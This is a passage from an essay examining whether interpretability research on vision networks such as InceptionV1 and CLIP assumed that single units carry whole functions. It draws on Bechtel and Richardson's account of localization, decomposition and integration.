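These cases are better evidence than another look at the top images, because we would expect a detector of pointed shapes to respond to pool tables but would have no reason to expect that from an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars. But a V-shaped contour does not obviously explain the furry legs that Olah and colleagues reported. Reinterpreting this unit also does not explain the car circuit, where the evidence for superposition came from different units.

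Cammarata proposes that units usually have one central function and acquire related ones during training, which he calls recursive generalization. Most of his broader evidence comes from language models. He estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. A 2023 project he worked on interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the model's units. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2023 project counted a unit only if a short explanation captured more than half of the variation in its activation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also warns in *I Can See Everything* against treating the rise as a like-for-like improvement.

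Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubted that anyone could show that an explanation of part of what a unit does is complete.

Part of this dispute is about vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs, so any unit has a single concept if the whole set is given one name. Unit 4e:55 has at least two functions when described in terms of objects, but may have only one when described in terms of shapes. The two readings still predict different responses. If the unit detects a contour, plain drawings of a V should excite it without any fur or metal, and a cat's face with the pointed outline hidden should excite it much less.

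## How far the researchers assumed direct localization

Researchers disagree about whether unit 4e:55 responds to cats and cars or to a V-shaped contour, but both sides are trying to describe what one unit does. Researchers may study single units because they believe each function has its own unit, as biologists once believed that fermentation had its own enzyme, or simply because units are easy to find, record and switch off. They mostly wrote cautiously about units, but most of their methods could return only single units as answers.

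### What the papers said about units

In the paper introducing Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues wrote that they expected networks to learn "partially nonlocal representations", and that a concept often matches a combination of units. They scored single units anyway to measure how disentangled a layer was, meaning how closely its variables match the separate factors of a problem. In a fully disentangled layer, one unit might vary only with lamps and another only with cars. Single-unit scores show how close a layer comes to this ideal, so a low score is as informative as a high one.

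The researchers' default hypothesis was that units are no more meaningful than other directions, and the rotation experiment gave evidence against it. But their alternative, that the units form "a meaningful decomposition learned by the network", is a stronger claim than a comparison with random directions can support.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues treated features, rather than units, as the basic parts of a network and defined a feature as a direction. A single unit is one such direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit, so the definition covers both features in one unit and features spread over many. In practice, they expected a single unit to be enough to represent a feature most of the time. They wrote that features are "often simply individual neurons", and that they had come to believe, after thousands of hours of study, that neurons are typically understandable.

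Goh and colleagues rejected the name "grandmother neuron" for the units they found in CLIP because the units also respond to associated subjects, and "concept neuron" because it might lead people to read too much into the units. They preferred "topic feature", and described a person unit as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. Yet they also wrote as if a unit had the whole ability to recognize someone, saying that the Spider-Man unit "knows his secret identity" and that the model develops "dedicated neurons" for some people.

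### What the methods could find

Bechtel and Richardson distinguish two ways of studying what a system's parts do. In an analytic strategy, researchers isolate physical parts and then determine what each contributes. In a synthetic strategy, they first work out which operations could produce the behaviour and then look for parts that carry them out. Studies of units are mostly analytic and take their parts from the network's design. An analytic study can show that a part has no clear function, but it cannot by itself show which other parts would have been better.

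Network Dissection gave each unit at most one label, although Bau and colleagues knew that a unit could pass the threshold for several concepts. Goh developed a tool for searching CLIP's units, and he and Michael Petrov discovered the Spider-Man unit among the dataset examples. Searches like these can find single units but not a feature spread over 50 of them, so the catalogue has no entry for whatever lets CLIP recognize San Francisco.

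The most detailed case studies also focused on units that were easy to interpret. The ten curve detectors make up 2 per cent of the units in their layer, and the 15 high-low frequency detectors make up 6 per cent of theirs. The claim about typical neurons rests on a much broader survey. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) describe how the team sorted the units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families, using feature visualizations to represent the units. Later experiments found that people are poor at predicting a unit's ordinary behaviour from such images, so the survey is weaker evidence than the studies of curve and high-low frequency detectors.

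Calling a neuron a "detector" makes a further assumption, which an example in Bechtel (1997), *Dynamics and Decomposition*, helps to explain. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the flywheel speeds up, arms on a spindle swing outwards, and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. A computer program for the same job might measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction. The governor has no parts for these operations. Its arms swing, and it takes a further step to explain that their angle carries information about speed.

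"Lamp detector" describes a unit in terms of the network's task, much as "measures the speed" describes a part by its job. "High-low frequency detector" is closer to "arms that swing", because it describes what the unit responds to but not how the network uses it. If Schubert and colleagues had called the same units boundary detectors, they would have assumed the use they later tried to trace in the weights. The two readings of unit 4e:55 differ in a similar way, since "cats and cars" refers to objects the network has to recognize and "V-shaped contour" to a pattern in the image.

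### Units explained by their parts

The best evidence against the charge of direct localization is that the Circuits researchers traced how units connect as well as naming them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers of InceptionV1. One set of units responds to heads that face left and another to heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, and both then excite units that respond to a head facing either way.

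A simplified version shows what the inhibition achieves. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. Each pathway subtracts the other's evidence, and the network sets negative results to zero:

L′ = max(0, L − R)

R′ = max(0, R − L)

The final unit adds L′ and R′. A left-facing head with L = 3 and R = 1 gives 2 + 0 = 2, and its mirror image also gives 2. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts with L = 3 and R = 3 gives 0. A unit that added L and R instead would give 4 for each head and 6 for the jumble, so it would wrongly respond more strongly to the jumble than to either head.

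The label "dog-head detector" for the final unit summarizes work divided among many units. The real circuit is more complicated, because parts of heads also influence the later units by more direct routes. Olah and colleagues inferred the circuit from the weights and left it to later work to test the circuit by editing those weights.

The families of curve and frequency detectors are further evidence, because each family divides one function among several units. In its acknowledgements, *Zoom In* credits Brian Wandell with pressing the team in 2019 on the importance of families and on their failure to use tuning curves, so part of the move away from single units came from outside criticism.

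In the essay that introduced the project, Olah and colleagues also reported polysemantic units in the same network as the curve detectors. This complicates the history in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025). On their account, early vision research suggested a simple match between neurons and features, and researchers questioned this match as networks became larger and more complex. But Szegedy and colleagues had already questioned it in 2013, partly with a small network for reading digits.

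### Which capacity belongs to which part

Whether a claim counts as direct localization depends on what one takes to be the whole function. "Unit 379 detects curves of one orientation" assigns the whole function to one unit if the function is detecting curves of that orientation. But detecting those curves is only part of detecting curves in general, which is a small part of distinguishing objects. Every complex localization also assigns some subfunction to a component, so naming a unit after a single feature is not enough to make a claim direct localization.

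Researchers come closer to assuming direct localization when they attribute to a single neuron a capacity that the whole network visibly has, such as recognizing a person, and do not explain how simpler parts produce it. The main claims differ on these criteria.

| Claim | Where the researchers placed the function | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faces in video frames | One unit, with no account of its parts | Direct localization |
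| Recognizing scenes | Units for objects, often several per object | Complex localization |
| Network Dissection's labels | One label per unit, with no test of use | A measurement of how well units match concepts |
| Detecting curves | Ten units built from earlier families | Complex localization |
| Detecting changes in frequency | 15 units built from two groups of earlier units | Complex localization |
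| Recognizing emotions in CLIP | Short sums of units | Complex localization |
| Recognizing Spider-Man or Trump in CLIP | One prominent unit | Direct localization in some of the wording |
| Recognizing San Francisco in CLIP | No known unit or short list of units | Neither |

Even the face neuron only partly fits direct localization, because Le and colleagues chose the best neuron from many and did not claim that the others lacked information about faces. Network Dissection's labels amount to direct localization only if someone takes a label to be the unit's whole function, and the method never tested whether it was.

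The person units in CLIP are the hardest to classify. The whole system recognizes Trump, but a reader who learns that CLIP has a "Trump neuron" will naturally assume that the ability is located in that neuron. Goh and colleagues did not report removing the unit to see whether CLIP could still recognize him. Their comparison with topics suggests a more modest claim, that the unit measures how strongly an image is associated with Trump and the output combines this measurement with many others. This claim describes complex localization, and their evidence supports it better than it supports direct localization.

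### A working assumption or a belief

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compared their three main claims with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought it useful to state a strong version of an idea even if it might be false. They also meant their claims partly as proposals about how it is useful to understand networks. This is close to using localization as a heuristic.

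In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson argue that a heuristic for solving a problem is also an assumption about how the world is structured. Researchers who use localization assume that something in the system actually performs each function. They can do so without knowing whether this is true, and can judge only afterwards how well it explains the system's behaviour. Whether they treat localization as a heuristic or a settled belief therefore shows mainly in how they respond when it fails.

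The Circuits researchers mostly acted as if direct localization were a heuristic. They reported units that did not fit it, proposed superposition to explain them, and suggested ways of separating the mixed features. Olah later worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used directions instead of units as components. Bau and colleagues likewise tested whether units warranted labels before using the labels to compare networks.

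A weakness of the heuristic reading is that *Zoom In* gave no figure at which its claim about typical neurons would fail. Later estimates of the share of polysemantic units ranged from 18 to about 85 per cent, depending on the network and the method, and supporters could reconcile many of these figures with the word "typical". The essay was more exact about circuits, stating that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited.

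Researchers treated localization most like a belief when they interpreted individual units, for example by inferring that a unit detects lamps because the images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. This inference assumes that the unit has one function and that its strongest responses reveal it. In many early reports, researchers made the inference without testing either assumption.

### Mechanisms without privileged parts

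Philosophers who have applied theories of mechanism to neural networks mostly defend decomposing networks into parts, without insisting that the parts be single units. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should not expect functions to map neatly onto neurons or layers, because the relevant components may be circuits or patterns spread over many units. They regard decomposability as a matter of degree that experiments must settle. They also cite Freiesleben's conclusion that neither feature visualization nor Network Dissection is enough to establish what a part of a network does.

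The two philosophers are less careful about CLIP. They write that the discovery of units sensitive to both pictures and words made it easy to explain why written labels mislead the network. But the original experiments did not isolate any unit's contribution, so they gave researchers a place to look for an explanation but did not establish one.

Kästner and Crook also call the hand-written curve circuit a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. It severely tested whether the proposed operations are enough to detect drawn curves, but not whether the natural units also do other things.

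Rabiza likewise thinks that single neurons are often inadequate units of explanation. He discusses an objection from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who doubts that a map of parts can explain a system whose parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. He replies that circuits and patterns of activation are larger parts with clearer roles.

Rabiza also considers whether a network is a mechanism at all. A strict account of mechanisms requires physical parts, but a computer usually simulates a network by multiplying tables of numbers, so no piece of hardware corresponds permanently to the lamp unit. Rabiza replies that an explanation can describe how a computation is organized and leave out its physical details, as a sketch of a mechanism does. On this view, localizing a function in a unit means giving its place in the computation. Researchers can still test the claim by setting the unit's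 output to zero, wherever the computer stores it.

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of parts. In biology, an explanation of an organ and an explanation of its cells can both be correct, and researchers choose between them depending on their purpose. Similarly, units might suit one purpose and directions another. But a set of parts can still be wrong for a given purpose. In the radar study described earlier, choosing units by their response to speckle was a poor way to repair the network, though those labels might be useful for something else.

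Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" to mean either a property of the input, such as a curve, or the internal component that represents it. This ambiguity makes localization look easier than it is. Someone who has shown that a network represents curves may start to speak of "the curve feature" as a component of the network, without having shown that a single component represents curves.

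*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that the more a system supports localization, the more interpretable its mechanisms are, and that designers should therefore build this constraint into a network's architecture. This may be a good way to build networks, but the argument does not show that ordinary training produces localized functions.

Critics of localization in biology object more generally that some explanations in neuroscience use neither decomposition nor localization. Silberstein and Chemero define mechanistic explanation by both, so they count these explanations as exceptions to it. A follow-up to Silberstein and Chemero's paper argues that defenders of mechanism must either keep the definition and accept that many biological systems lie outside it, or loosen the definition until "mechanism" excludes almost nothing.

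Research on vision networks faces a version of this dilemma. If only units count as components, CLIP's recognition of San Francisco is a counterexample to localization. If any weighted sum of units counts, researchers can find a component for almost any function, so localizing a function tells us little. Researchers can avoid both problems by counting a weighted sum only when there is evidence that later layers use it, but establishing localization this way is much harder than labeling a component.

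### Integration without feedback

In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel associates complex localization with systems in which processing runs only forward, and integrated systems with the discovery of feedback. By that standard, an ordinary convolutional network cannot be an integrated system while it processes an image. But the broader definition in Bechtel and Richardson's book also allows integration through mutual correction between subsystems.

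The parts of a network can depend on each other even if the network has no loops. In the dog-head circuit, the left-facing pathway inhibits the right-facing one in the next layer, and the right-facing pathway can then affect the left-facing one in the layer after that. The pathways can therefore correct each other, although activity never returns to the same unit. A network with feedback that runs for ten steps performs the same computation as a ten-layer feedforward network that repeats the same weights.

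A researcher can still describe the functions of the dog-head pathways separately, so the circuit is closer to complex localization than to an integrated system. In a decomposable system, each component depends on the others only through its inputs, affects them only through its outputs, and has a function of its own. The design of a convolutional network guarantees the first two conditions for every unit, so the dispute is about whether each unit has its own function.

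Training gives a stronger reason to expect integration. The error at the output determines how every weight changes, and it is passed backwards through the later layers to the earlier ones, so a unit's weights depend on the units that use its output. Bechtel and Richardson quote the biologist Richard Levins on systems whose parts "have evolved together, and are not even obviously separable". The parts of a trained network have also developed together in this sense, but they may still be separable.

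An experiment from 1991 shows that joint training can produce a division of labour. As Bechtel describes it, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto trained three small networks together with a fourth that chose which of them would respond. The task was to report either the identity of a letter or its location. One network came to handle identity and another location, although the researchers had not assigned these jobs. They had, however, divided the system into separate networks in advance, and an ordinary layer has no such divisions.

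Some labels could still be meaningful even if the network were integrated. Bechtel's example is a model of the macaque visual system with 32 brain regions and about 300 sets of connections between them, most of which run in both directions. Researchers still assign different work to different regions, such as processing colour or shape. To undermine a unit's label, a critic has to show that the unit's function changes with the activity of other units, not just that the units are connected. The closest examples are the door units in image generators and the butterfly unit in CLIP, whose effects depend on where in the picture they are active or which attention head passes on their output.

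Bechtel and Richardson discuss a proposal by the philosopher William Wimsatt to compare the strength of interactions within subsystems with the strength of those between them. The comparison would estimate how much error to expect from a model that treats the subsystems separately. A rough equivalent for units would be to remove them one at a time and in pairs. Suppose removing unit A lowers a network's accuracy by 4 points and removing unit B lowers it by 6. If removing both lowers it by 10, separate descriptions of A and B predict the result. If the drop is 25, the separate descriptions leave 15 points unexplained, perhaps because each unit can largely make up for the loss of the other. If the drop is only 6, A may work only in combination with B, so removing B also removes A's contribution.
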